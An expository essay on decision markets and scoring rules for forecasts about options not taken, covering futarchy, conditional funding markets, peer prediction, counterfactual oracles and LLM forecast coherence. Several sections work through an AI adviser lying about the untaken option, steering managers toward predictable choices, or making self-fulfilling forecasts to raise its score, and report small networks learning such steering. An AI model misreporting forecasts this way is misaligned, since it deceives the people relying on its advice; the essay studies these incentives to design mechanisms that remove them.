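The Uniswap Foundation, which supports a cryptocurrency exchange, followed with a real-money market in July 2025. Uniswap Foundation's *Conditional Funding Markets launch for Unichain lending protocols* names four lending services, Compound, Euler, Morpho and Venus, as candidates for a single $100,000 grant. Traders bet for five days on each service's average deposits on the Unichain blockchain over the following 30 days. Schreder (2025), in *Builder Update #34*, reports that 29 forecasters traded more than $70,000 and that Morpho won. Its deposits averaged $207 million, 11.8% more than the forecast, which was therefore about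 $185 million.

That is far more accurate than the Optimism forecasts, and real stakes may be part of the reason. A 30-day average is also easier to predict than growth over 84 days, especially for a service that already has large deposits. Schreder mentions difficulties with insider participation and the complexity of the forecasts. The result is one outcome for one funded service, so it can't show whether Euler would have used the $100,000 better or what Morpho's deposits would have been without the money.

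### Tests with a known best choice

Games and laboratory experiments avoid this difficulty because the organisers can know which choice was best. Soon after the coin market, Manifold's users played rock-paper-scissors against one opponent, Tumbles, in a match won by the first side to take four rounds. Tumbles committed to a move before each round. Traders then bet on whether Manifold would win the match if it played rock, paper or scissors, and Manifold played the option with the highest price. Manifold won 4–3, but a side playing at random would win such a match half the time.

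A 2026 laboratory study at Chapman University measured the quality of decisions rather than the accuracy of prices. Subjects received scattered clues that ruled out possible states of the world, and traded through an automated market maker of Hanson's design. A conditional market let them influence what their organisation did, so the experimenters could check whether they had inferred the true state and made the best choice for it. Informed subjects coordinated perfectly and chose the best option in some sessions, but failed to coordinate in others. The experimenters describe the task as mentally demanding.

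Those failures matter for So8res's defence, which requires traders to work out what explains a price and whether their own bid will tip the decision. Some groups of Chapman subjects went wrong even though they had good information and no outside stake. The experimenters also designed sessions with uninformed traders, to test whether the market still leads to good decisions when some bids carry no information.

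## How to score advice about options that are not taken

When managers score an AI adviser only on the option they take, it can raise its score by lying about the other. Suppose they count a launch as a success if the model reaches its revenue target within a year without a serious incident. The adviser has found a fault that will take weeks to repair. It correctly believes that the launch has a 60% chance of success if the managers delay and 5% if they release now. They will take whichever option has the higher forecast, then score that forecast with a quadratic rule.

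If the adviser reports both figures honestly, the managers delay, and its expected score is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the adviser instead reports 1% for a delay and 5% for a release, the managers release. The forecast for a release was honest, so the expected score is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905. The launch will almost certainly fail, and the adviser will score highly for predicting that. Nobody will find out that the 1% was false, because nobody will see how a delayed launch would have gone.

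A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best answer to a given question, but an honest forecaster still scores higher on questions whose answers are nearly certain. An adviser that influences the decision also influences which of its forecasts is scored, so it can gain by misreporting. In *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010), Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive if the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast. The incentive can arise even when no outcome is nearly certain. In their example, which Hudson (2024) describes in *Joint Scoring Rules*, the better option has a 50% chance of success and the worse one 25%. Under the logarithmic rule, an honest adviser has an expected score of −0.69. If it instead gives the better option a 20% chance, the decision-maker takes the worse option and the adviser's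 expected score rises to −0.56. The decision-maker could reward successes more than failures, but would then have to specify the value of every possible outcome.

Traders in a decision market face a different temptation, which is to steer the decision toward an option whose forecast they can improve. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, imagine a company choosing between solar and wind power. Its market pays each trader for improving on the previous forecast for the chosen option, and currently gives solar a 2/3 chance of making a profit and wind a 2/5 chance. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks solar's chance is only 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind cannot make a profit, the company chooses solar, the worse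 option, and the trader expects to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

### A chance for every option

Chen and colleagues' remedy is to leave the decision partly to chance. The managers give each option some positive probability p, draw one at random, and divide the score by the p of the option they drew. If they take an option one time in twenty, they multiply its score by 20. Write S_a for the expected ordinary score of the forecast about option a. The adviser's expected reward is then

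Σ_a p_a × (S_a / p_a) = Σ_a S_a.

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser gains nothing by changing them. It can raise its reward only by improving each forecast, as if the managers were going to try every option.

In the example, an honest adviser now has an expected score of 0.52 for its delay forecast and 0.905 for its release forecast, or 1.425 in total, whatever probabilities the managers use. Suppose the adviser instead reports 1% for a delay. That forecast would score −0.96 after a success and almost 1 after a failure, so its expected score would be 0.6 × (−0.96) + 0.4 × 1.00, or about −0.18. The release forecast would still have an expected score of 0.905, so lying would lower the adviser's expected total from 1.425 to about 0.73.

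Chen and colleagues compare the managers to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. If students know which questions are likely to be graded, they neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being graded and weighting the questions less likely to be chosen more heavily.

The managers must give every option a positive chance of being taken. No rule can reward knowledge about an option that they will never take, as in Dynomight's proof about payouts in futarchy. Chen and colleagues show that every decision market that strictly rewards honesty must meet this requirement. With a single expert there are exceptions, but only for a negligible set of forecasts. The managers can set the probabilities after reading the forecasts, as long as the adviser trusts them not to set any at zero.

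Dividing by the probability also removes confounding. In the earlier example, managers delayed 90% of launches after a private warning and 10% of launches without one. If they choose at random with those probabilities, they can multiply the adviser's score after a delay by 1/0.9 if there was a warning and by 1/0.1 if there wasn't. The 1,800 delayed launches with a warning then count as 2,000, and the 800 without one count as 8,000. Their 540 and 24 incidents count as 600 and 240. An adviser that has no access to the warnings then scores best by reporting 840 in 10,000, or 8.4%, which is the risk if someone forces a delay. Under ordinary scoring, it would report 21.7%. Statisticians use the same weights to estimate effects from uneven samples. The method works only if the managers know the probability behind each decision, which they don't when they decide by instinct.

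### What the randomness costs

The managers must sometimes take an option they expect to be worse. In the example, each time they randomly release instead of delaying, the chance of success falls by 55 percentage points. The managers can do this less often, but the payments then become larger.

| Chance of taking the worse option | Average loss in the chance of success | Multiplier on that option's score |
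|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 points | 10 |
| 5% | 2.75 points | 20 |
| 1% | 0.55 points | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.055 points | 1,000 |

When the chance of release is set at 5%, an honest adviser usually earns 0.72 or 0.29, depending on whether the delayed launch succeeds. If the draw selects release, the adviser earns 19.9 when the launch fails and loses 16.1 when it succeeds. Chen, Kash and colleagues show in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that the organiser's worst-case loss grows without limit as the smallest probability approaches zero. The average payment doesn't depend on the probabilities, so an organiser who can absorb large swings should make bad options as rare as the budget allows.

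Large, rare payments are a problem for human advisers, who mostly dislike risk and may distort their forecasts to avoid it. Large, rare scores also make it harder to train an AI. If the unfavoured option is chosen 1% of the time, a hundred decisions yield about one score for it, and that score is a hundred times the usual size. The scores are correct on average, but a model needs a great many decisions to learn from them, and Hudson points out that arbitrarily small probabilities require arbitrarily large amounts of data.

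*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) presents the scheme in a form that traders may find easier to use. If there is a 5% chance of a delay, a contract on a successful delay pays $20 if the developer delays and the launch succeeds, and otherwise pays nothing, with no refund. A trader who thinks a delayed launch has a 60% chance of success values the contract at 0.05 × 0.6 × $20, or 60 cents. The price can therefore be read as the chance that a delayed launch succeeds, just as it could if a delay were certain.

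Randomising is easiest when a bad draw wastes only effort. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a project, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, to forecast whether published social science findings would hold up if someone repeated the study. The programme covered about 3,000 publications, but other teams would test only about 100 findings with new data and 150 with existing datasets. Forecasters who guessed which findings the teams would test could have neglected the rest, and the organisers hoped eventually to let forecasts guide the choice of tests. They adopted decision markets for both reasons. Repeating a study that the forecasts rate as uninteresting takes time and money, but it doesn't hurt anyone.

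### Paying for results

Managers who can't randomise can ask the adviser for a recommendation and pay the adviser based on the outcome. Suppose the developer measures the outcome with the 0-to-100 index combining revenue and safety, and pays $10 per point. The adviser then wants the developer to take the option with the higher expected index. Lying about either option to get the worse one chosen would lower its expected pay.

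Oesterheld and Conitzer show in *Decision Scoring Rules* that every rule that rewards honest recommendations amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the result. The managers can find out how good the adviser expects the recommended option to be by offering shares that pay $1 per index point and gradually raising the price. An adviser that stops buying at $74 expects an index of 74.

The managers can strictly reward the adviser for revealing the expected result of the recommended option, but nothing else about it. An expected index of 74 could mean a nearly certain 74, or a 92.5% chance of 80 and a 7.5% chance of zero. If the managers paid extra for distinguishing these cases, the adviser would again have a reason to recommend whatever is easiest to predict. All they learn about the rejected option is that the adviser thinks it is no better. Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that if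 there are several advisers, none should be allowed to sell shares short, because a short-seller profits when the project goes badly.

The scheme also depends on the index, because an adviser rewarded according to its score will recommend an option that raises the index by hiding incidents, if one exists. Hudson adds that the scheme can fail when the outcome changes what the decision-makers want or whether they can report honestly.

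### Forecasting something that everyone will see

Another way to avoid random decisions is to score advisers on a proxy that the decision-maker will observe whichever option she takes. Wang and Pfeiffer (2023), in *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, imagine a company choosing between two product lines. The decision-maker has private evidence about one of them and asks experts to forecast that evidence. She already has the evidence, so she can score the forecasts and then take the best option every time.

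The developer could commission sealed tests of the current model and of an early repaired version. Suppose each test comes out favourable with probability 2/3 if a launch would succeed and 1/3 if it would fail, the accuracy that Wang and Pfeiffer use in their simulations. An adviser who gives a launch a probability q of success should then forecast a favourable test with probability

1/3 + q/3.

For a delay and a release, that gives 53% and 35%. The managers can convert these forecasts back into 60% and 5%.

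A noisy proxy reduces the penalty for lying. Claiming 1% for a delay now means forecasting a favourable test at 34% instead of 53%, which lowers the expected score by only 0.08, compared with 0.70 if the managers could observe the delayed launch itself. The managers can compensate by attaching larger rewards and penalties to the score. A harder problem is that the conversion requires knowing how well the test predicts success, which the developer can learn from its records only for options it took. The adviser also has no reason to reveal a danger that the test wouldn't detect.

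Wang and Pfeiffer assume that the experts' evidence is independent of the decision-maker's. If she has no evidence of her own, she can get it from one expert by giving that expert a share of the profit, or from two experts by paying them for agreement. None of these experts may collude with the forecasters.

Language models add another difficulty when they produce the result used for scoring. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) argues that an adviser's report should influence the decision but not the result used to score it. If a model reads the report before judging the test, a persuasive report might change the judgment. Della Penna shows that this can reduce the advantage of honesty by at most 2Lε, where L is the range of possible payments and ε is the largest distortion in the judgment's probability compared with a judge whom the report can't influence. Quadratic scores range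 from −1 to 1, so a distortion of 5 percentage points could reduce the advantage by up to 0.2. A reduction that large would make the lie about a delay profitable, since the lie otherwise lowers the adviser's score by only 0.08.

### Markets in tomorrow's prices

The blogger Scott Alexander proposed a different use of proxies in *Mantic Monday* in January 2026. His example is a market on economic growth conditional on which party wins the next US presidential election. He supposes that Democratic policies would add three percentage points more to growth than Republican ones, whatever else happens. He also supposes that someone may strike oil before the election, which would raise growth under either party and make voters favour the incumbent Republicans.

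| | Chance | Growth under a Democrat | Growth under a Republican | Chance that the Republican wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No oil | 75% | 5% | 2% | 50% |
| Oil | 25% | 10% | 7% | 90% |

A Republican wins 60% of the time overall, and oil accounts for more than a third of those victories. Expected growth given a Republican win is (0.225 × 7% + 0.375 × 2%) / 0.6 = 3.875%. Expected growth given a Democratic win is (0.025 × 10% + 0.375 × 5%) / 0.4, or about 5.31%. The gap is 1.44 points, less than half the true effect.

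Alexander would add secondary markets, in which people bet on what the conditional prices will be on the day before the election. By then everyone will know about the oil. If someone has found it, the Democratic price will be 10% and the Republican price 7%. If not, they will be 5% and 2%. Today's forecast of the Democratic price is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 10% = 6.25%, and the forecast of the Republican price is 3.25%, which gives the correct gap of three points. The organiser can settle all these bets whoever wins, because both prices exist the day before the election. In the two-coin market, secondary markets should have priced the rigged coin at about 59 cents instead of 90.

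The correction works only for facts that traders learn in time. Alexander gives the example of an economy that is improving before any statistics show it. People who feel better off vote Republican, and growth rises later under the winner, so prices are still biased on the last day. The correction would also miss anything that happens after the last prices. In the developer's case, if traders never hear about the private warning, prices on the eve of the decision will imply risks of 21.7% for a delay and 6.2% for a release, and the secondary markets will accurately predict both wrong figures.

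Another problem arises when prices determine or nearly determine the outcome. On the last day, traders know which option will lose and that the organiser will refund their bets on it. Someone with a large position in the secondary market could therefore push the losing option's final price up or down at little cost and collect on the secondary bet. Elections are less exposed because both candidates usually still have a chance.

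### Rejecting at random

In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests that a futarchy randomise in one direction only, by randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals it would otherwise accept. Failing to make a planned change usually does much less harm than making an unplanned one. Hanson expects this to give good estimates of what happens when a proposal is rejected, while estimates of what happens when one is accepted could still be biased.

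The contracts would have to depend on the decision being random. In the Bronze Bull example, the chance of good times was 70% after an approval and 30% after a rejection. If the organisers also reject 5% of approved proposals at random, the chance after a rejection rises only to 32%. There are too few random rejections to change much about what traders can infer from a rejection.

Critics of futarchy make the same objection to deciding 5% of all cases by coin flip, because this would move the 70% and 30% only to 69% and 31%. The objection is sound for contracts that pay out after every decision, but not for contracts that stand only when the coin decides. A coin flip is equally likely to lead to approval in good times and bad, so approval by coin gives no information about the economy, even if the organisers use the coin in just one case in a thousand.

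*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* recommends that organisers cancel all bets and follow the market's advice in most cases, selected at random. In the rest, they let the bets stand and choose an option at random. In the essay's example, someone asks for $600,000 for a marketing campaign that will be worth $1.2 million if a big cryptocurrency exchange joins in and $100,000 if it doesn't. The exchange has a 20% chance of joining, so the campaign loses $280,000 on average. It can still pass an ordinary futarchy, because the proposer can arrange for the exchange's answer to arrive during trading, and buyers get a refund if the answer is no. Under random settlement, buyers would also have to pay for the cases where the exchange says no.

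Some threats would work even if the effect of paying were estimated perfectly. The essay describes a company that provides trading funds to a project and threatens to withdraw them unless the project gives it an overpriced grant. If the threat is credible, paying is better than refusing.

### Cheap manipulation, and pooled markets

If bets rarely stand, however, manipulators rarely lose money. Suppose a coin decides 1% of cases and bets stand only in those. In the other 99%, the managers take the option with the higher price 80% of the time. A supplier who would earn $1 million from an immediate release can buy release contracts until their price is the higher one. The managers then follow that price and release 79.2% of the time. The supplier loses money on the contracts only if the coin picks a release, which happens 0.5% of the time. Since

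0.792 × $1 million = 0.005 × $158.4 million,

the supplier could afford to lose almost 160 times the prize in that event and still break even on average. This somewhat overstates the incentive, because the managers would sometimes have released anyway. If they take the lower-priced option in the remaining 20% of cases, the figure is about 120 times. That is still a great deal of money, and honest traders who bet against the supplier also have only a 0.5% chance of being paid.

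The usual reply is that many markets can share the same money. Suppose organisers run 1,000 markets and announce that they will void all but one, chosen at random. A trader with $1,000 can stake all of it in every market, because only one set of bets will stand. If the trader's bets earn 10% on average, the expected profit is $100, the same as from betting $1 in each of 1,000 markets that all paid out. Whoever subsidises the markets can also promise the same money to all 1,000. In a version of this idea from Dynomight's 2022 essay on prediction markets, investors bet on the results of a hundred proposed experiments, and organisers run 5% of them and refund the bets on the rest.

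Pooling addresses the complaint that rare settlement leaves honest traders with too little money to bet or too little reward for research. It doesn't stop a rich manipulator from concentrating on the one decision that matters to them. Contracts like Wang and Pfeiffer's come closer to preventing this. If a contract gives no refund and pays $200 when the 0.5% event and the predicted outcome both happen, a supplier who overpays by 10 cents loses 10 cents on average, as in an ordinary market. The difficulty for the managers is then finding someone who can guarantee those payouts. A pool of many markets could spread that risk, but a single developer with a few launches a year has too few markets to do so.

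### Forecasts that change what they predict

So far the adviser could affect events only by influencing which option the managers took. A forecast can also change the outcome directly, which researchers call performative prediction. Hudson's example is inflation forecasts, which affect what people buy and therefore inflation.

Suppose the adviser publishes a probability r that hackers will attack the new model, and publicity attracts hackers, so that the true probability is 0.3 + 0.5r. A forecast of 60% is accurate, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6, and its expected quadratic score is 0.52. If the adviser forecasts an attack with certainty, the true probability rises to 80%, and the expected score is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.60. The second forecast is inaccurate and makes an attack more likely, but it earns a higher expected score because an 80% risk is easier to predict than a 60% one.

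Training on past events doesn't directly reward a model for influencing outcomes through its forecasts, because a forecast can't change what has already happened. Hudson argues that this behavior could still arise if a model searches for the forecast with the best expected score, or if developers keep whichever models score best once deployed.

Stuart Armstrong's counterfactual oracle, described in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017), removes this incentive. The system writes down its forecast, and a random device then determines whether anyone will read it. If nobody reads it, an automatic process later scores it against what happened. If people read it, the system gets a fixed reward whatever happens. The system can therefore gain only by being accurate when nobody reads its forecast, and an unread forecast can't influence anyone. In the example, it would report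 30%, the risk when nothing is published.

This design randomises who sees the advice rather than what the managers do. Occasionally deciding without advice usually does much less harm than occasionally taking the worst option. However, the oracle's forecast applies only if nobody reads it. If the developer publishes the 30% forecast, the risk becomes 45%. The oracle also doesn't solve the problem of scoring advice about options that are not taken. Its forecast about a delay can be scored only if the managers delay without reading it, and whatever leads them to delay may be a confounder.

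### Advisers in competition

Managers could ask for a forecast for each option, so that the adviser takes into account how they will respond, but this brings back the original lie about the delay. Hudson's solution is to use two or more advisers and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The rewards add up to zero, so an adviser gains nothing by making the outcome easier to predict, because that would raise everyone's score equally.

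In one version, the managers believe the most favourable forecast for each option, then take the best option. Suppose one adviser falsely reports 1% for a delay and the other honestly reports 60%. The managers believe the 60% and delay, and the liar expects to score −0.18 − 0.52, or about −0.70. If both report 1%, the managers release and both score zero. But either adviser could then switch to 60%, cause a delay, and expect to gain 0.70 from the other. Exaggerating also leads to an expected loss. If an adviser gives an immediate release a 90% chance, the managers will release, but the adviser expects to lose about 1.4 to a rival that said 5%.

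Hudson proves that when advisers compete for payments that sum to zero, managers can always take the best option, without randomising, and get honest forecasts for it. Among scoring rules that treat outcomes and advisers symmetrically, only this kind of competition can achieve this. Ordinary training for accuracy is therefore unlikely to produce the right incentives by accident.

The result is weaker for rejected options. A false forecast about a rejected option scores the same as a true one, unless it is so far off that a rival could gain by getting the managers to take that option. For example, two advisers could both say that a release has a 2% chance of success when the true chance is 5%, and neither would score lower for it. Managers who want accurate forecasts for rejected options still have to take some of them at random. Hudson shows that they can limit the random choices to options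 they would be willing to take, and give catastrophic ones no chance.

Hudson's theorems also assume that all the advisers know the true probabilities. If one adviser knows something about releases that the other doesn't, it expects to win more when the managers release, so it has a reason to steer them toward releasing. The trader in the solar and wind market had the same incentive. If the advisers share a mistake, competition doesn't give them a reason to notice it.

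Hudson tested the idea on small neural networks that forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight possible actions. With ordinary training, the networks learned to steer a simulated decision-maker towards predictable actions. Their forecasts for the chosen action improved, but their forecasts across all actions got worse and the decision-maker stopped benefiting. With competitive training, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results improved. Competition between two different forecasts from the same network also removed manipulation the network had already learned, faster than training in which forecasts had no influence. The experiment supports the theory, but it is weak evidence about advisers with different information, because the networks competed only against copies or variants of themselves.

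### Choices that nobody can leave to chance

Randomising works only if the managers will carry out whichever option is drawn. Hudson observes that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random. If advisers expect the managers to draw again whenever a dangerous option comes up, the true probability of that option is zero, and advisers can again lie about it without being penalised.

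Some actions are unsuitable for random selection because nobody can reverse them. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, can't get them back. It would be reckless to release at random a model that testers think could help someone make a biological weapon, or to launch a military strike in order to score a forecast. Even if the chance were set at 1%, the release or strike would happen, on average, once in every hundred such decisions. A hospital that knows a treatment works can't withhold it from random patients to find out how good its advisers are.

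Other decisions are too rare for randomisation to work. A developer that launches four models a year and randomises 5% of its launch decisions would make one random decision every five years on average, and by then it would probably have replaced the adviser.

The developer can choose at random when it considers every option acceptable, such as between two launch dates a week apart or between groups of users who could get access first. It can also follow Hanson and randomly delay a few launches that it would have approved. But it can't responsibly randomise the release of models that it would have held back after a warning. Over time it could score its adviser's forecasts about delaying models that seem safe, but not the forecasts about releasing models that seem dangerous, which managers depend on whenever they decide to wait.

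## Rewarding forecasts by agreement or consistency

Dividing an adviser's score by the probability that managers choose an option works only if they sometimes choose it. For a release they would never risk, they can still reward several advisers for agreeing with one another, or check whether one adviser's answers to related questions are consistent.

### Paying for a match

If managers simply pay people for giving the same answer, people will give the answer they expect from others. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) shows this with product reviews, and the same numbers can apply to safety testers. Suppose a model is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A tester has a 15% chance of finding an apparent fault in a sound model and a 55% chance in a flawed one. A tester who finds a fault will think the model is probably flawed, but she still sees a 54% chance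 that a second tester will find nothing. If the managers pay for matching reports, she has an incentive to say that she found nothing.

Under peer prediction, the managers instead use her report to forecast the second tester's report, and score that forecast. They forecast a 46% chance that the second tester will report a fault if she reports one, and a 29% chance if she reports nothing. When she has found a fault, her expected score under the logarithmic rule is −0.69 if she reports it and −0.75 if she hides it.

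This works if the second tester is honest and the managers know how often tests mislead. Honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither tester gains by changing strategy alone. But it is also an equilibrium for both testers to always say they found nothing. Each then scores −0.34 every time, whereas honest testers average −0.63.

Dražen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) doesn't require managers to know the error rates. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how common each answer will be. An answer then scores the logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share (a geometric average of everyone's predictions), so it earns more if it is surprisingly common. Respondents also earn a separate score for predicting the shares well. With a large number of the same testers, all honest, the answers score as follows:

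| | Testers reporting a fault | Predicted share | Score for "fault" | Score for "no fault" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model | 55% | 37% | 0.38 | −0.30 |
| Sound model | 15% | 31% | −0.73 | 0.22 |

A tester who found a fault thinks there is a 79% chance that the model is flawed. She therefore expects to score 0.15 for reporting the fault and −0.19 for hiding it. Honesty has the higher expected score because her own finding makes her expect more faults than the others predict. This again assumes that the others are honest and that everyone began with the same beliefs about models and tests.

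### Predicting the other team

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide people with good forecasting records into two teams that cannot communicate, and reward each person for coming close to the other team's median forecast. In their example, Anna, Bob and Charlie each estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if their numbers match. They could match by all saying zero, by all saying 100 million after a quick search, or by all saying 500 million after serious work. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious work, and believe that such work leads everyone to the same number, they can win only by doing it too.

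The method also has forecasters estimate a policy's effect directly. They estimate an outcome without the policy, then again assuming that the policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same at first. If forecasters follow this wording, they don't have to consider why a government would adopt the policy, so they don't confuse the policy's effect with a forecast conditional on its adoption.

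In June 2021, Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for accuracy, and another could win them for matching the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people who had excelled in earlier tournaments. A control group could win prizes only by lottery. On a standardised measure of error, where lower is better, the median was −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the matching group and −0.34 for the control group. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. On a second measure, which included the forecasters' ranges, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group (−0.51 against −0.61), a statistically significant difference.

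So people who try to match good forecasters do about as well as people who try to be right. But the superforecasters were competing for accuracy prizes on questions that would resolve within weeks. When a question never resolves, neither team has an outcome to predict.

The second study had no such outcomes. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen experienced forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of COVID-19, as things stood and under 13 policies or bundles. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. They expected a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year.

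The forecasts of deaths without new policies could be checked, at least roughly, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the count was just under 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 people had died by the end of September. Careful, separate teams can therefore agree and still be far off, though this error doesn't show that their ranking of policies was wrong.

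Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to the forecasters' choice of stay-at-home orders as the best single policy, though the orders studied were often less strict than the ones the forecasters ranked. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* that a match with the best study wouldn't impress him much, because the forecasters may just have found and repeated it. The two teams may have agreed with each other for the same reason.

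The reward also discourages people from using what only they know. To maximize the reward, a forecaster who has heard about the managers' private warning should ignore it if the other team hasn't heard about it. To address this problem, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 people on the other team independently has a 10% chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. This reasoning works better for an obscure article than for a company secret, which the whole team will probably miss. In an anonymous survey after the tournament, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though the differences were small on average.

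### A market that settles itself

Srinivasan and colleagues address the problem of private knowledge by letting forecasters see what others have reported. Their self-resolving market works as follows:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability.
2. After each report, the market closes with a small fixed probability.
3. When it closes, the last forecast becomes the reference, and takes the place of the outcome.
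4. Each earlier forecaster receives a payment for moving the market's forecast closer to the reference, except for the last few, who receive a flat fee.

If a forecaster changes the probability from p to q and the reference is r, the payment is

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Suppose the question is whether an incident would follow a delay, and an adviser raises the forecast from 10% to 20%. The adviser earns 0.085 if the last forecast is 25% and loses 0.053 if it is 8%.

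The last forecaster makes a good reference because they have seen the most. An adviser might still try to mislead them, since confident forecasts that agree earn more than uncertain ones that agree. The flat fees address this by ensuring that at least k other people, each with information of their own, report between any paid forecaster and the close. As k grows, a false report has less influence on the reference, until lying is no longer profitable. Because the market closes at random, nobody knows in advance that they will be the reference.

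Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if k is large enough and the following conditions hold:

- Everyone is rational, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and cares only about the expected payment, and everyone knows this.
- Everyone starts from a common prior, meaning the same probabilities for the answer and for what each person might learn, and everyone knows this too.
- Different private information always leads to different forecasts, so that others can work out what a forecaster knew.
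- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's information says nothing about another's.
- Everyone's information has at least some minimum value, and nobody's is close to conclusive.

If everyone repeats the same forecast, nobody improves on anybody else's and all the payments are zero. This is an advantage over peer prediction, where the testers who always said "no fault" earned more than honest ones. But the theorem doesn't rule out some bad equilibria, such as one where all the forecasters swap the meanings of "yes" and "no".

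The common prior matters a great deal for questions about untaken options. Suppose an incident followed an immediate release, and forecasters in a market report the probability that a delay would have prevented it. They know only the trial results that fitted models A and B equally well. A delay would have prevented the incident in model B but not in model A. The forecasters will all honestly report whatever confidence in model B they began with, whether that was 80% or 20%. In either case, the market would settle smoothly on a number that came entirely from the prior.

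Forecasters with different priors may have reason to lie. Brown and McCormick (2026), in the research plan *Carroll Mechanisms*, imagine two groups of traders, each with its own prior. Each group might dismiss the other's reports as noise. The last forecaster belongs to one of the groups, so the market pays everyone in the other group according to a prior they reject. They could earn more by reporting something they don't believe, so honesty is no longer an equilibrium.

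In the release example, suppose half the advisers put the risk after a delay at 8.4% and half at 21.7%, and neither half will change its estimate. An adviser earns the most on average by reporting the expected value of the reference. If the last forecaster is equally likely to come from either half, that value is about 15%, so every adviser has an incentive to report a number that none of them believes.

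Brown and McCormick conclude that a common prior is necessary for truthfulness. Their informal argument supports only the weaker conclusion that honesty can fail without one. They also suspect that honesty might partly survive if the priors are similar. Srinivasan and colleagues mention another way to secure honesty: put trusted forecasters last. The market then depends on whether those forecasters can judge the question.

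### Settling on evidence

*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes settling a market on submitted evidence instead of a final opinion. In its main example, the market is about which language model is better at some task. Traders can bet, submit test questions with answers, or do both. Each test question counts in favour of the models that answer it correctly.

Once the market has collected a set number of items, it draws the winner at random, with better odds for models that have more support. A model's chance is proportional to e^(θ/τ), where θ is the share of items in its favour and a larger τ makes the draw more random. If one model answers 70% of the questions correctly, another answers 60%, and τ is 0.1, the first has a 73% chance of winning. Hossain and colleagues prove that a trader can gain at most a small amount by misreporting a belief or withholding evidence.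 To catch bad evidence, they propose that a language model check each item and that traders stake money on disputes.

Outsiders can inspect this evidence, which is an advantage over a market that settles on somebody's final guess. Counting correct answers is close to what people mean by comparing language models. Hossain and colleagues also suggest using the method to judge policy effectiveness, where a count can mislead. If traders submitted genuine records of the 10,000 earlier launches, a simple count would show incidents after 21.7% of delays and 6.2% of immediate releases, so the market would favour immediate release. Traders who understood the confounding would still bet on release, because they are paid for predicting how the market will settle.

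### Consistent and wrong

Consistency checks look for errors that can be found without knowing the outcome, such as giving a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain. A Dutch book is a set of bets at a forecaster's stated probabilities that makes a profit whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities is coherent, meaning that it fits some probability distribution, exactly when nobody can make a Dutch book against it.

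In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) measure incoherence by the largest guaranteed profit per dollar staked. In one case, a model gave a 40% chance that a share's return would fall in one range, 38.33% for the range next to it, and 81.67% for the two ranges together, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone who bets a third of a dollar on each separate range and a third against the combination makes 1.1 cents wherever the return falls.

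Fifteen models answered questions about 14 events for each of 100 stock-date pairs, each question in a separate session. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, but the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91). Coherence may therefore help managers choose between advisers when no outcomes are available.

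Coherence also changes easily with the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B became much less coherent when the person asking mentioned a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Its incoherence almost disappeared when it was given all 14 questions together, presumably because it could make the numbers add up. Andrews and Sarkar stress that coherence is not the same as accuracy. A forecaster can be perfectly coherent while being certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150%.

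As the release example shows, checking forecasts for coherence reveals little about effects. The misleading figures of 21.7% for a delay and 6.2% for a release average to the overall risk of 10.2% when weighted by the chance of each outcome (26% and 74%), as the law of total probability requires. An adviser who holds these figures can't be Dutch-booked, even if the adviser wrongly concludes that delaying raises the risk.

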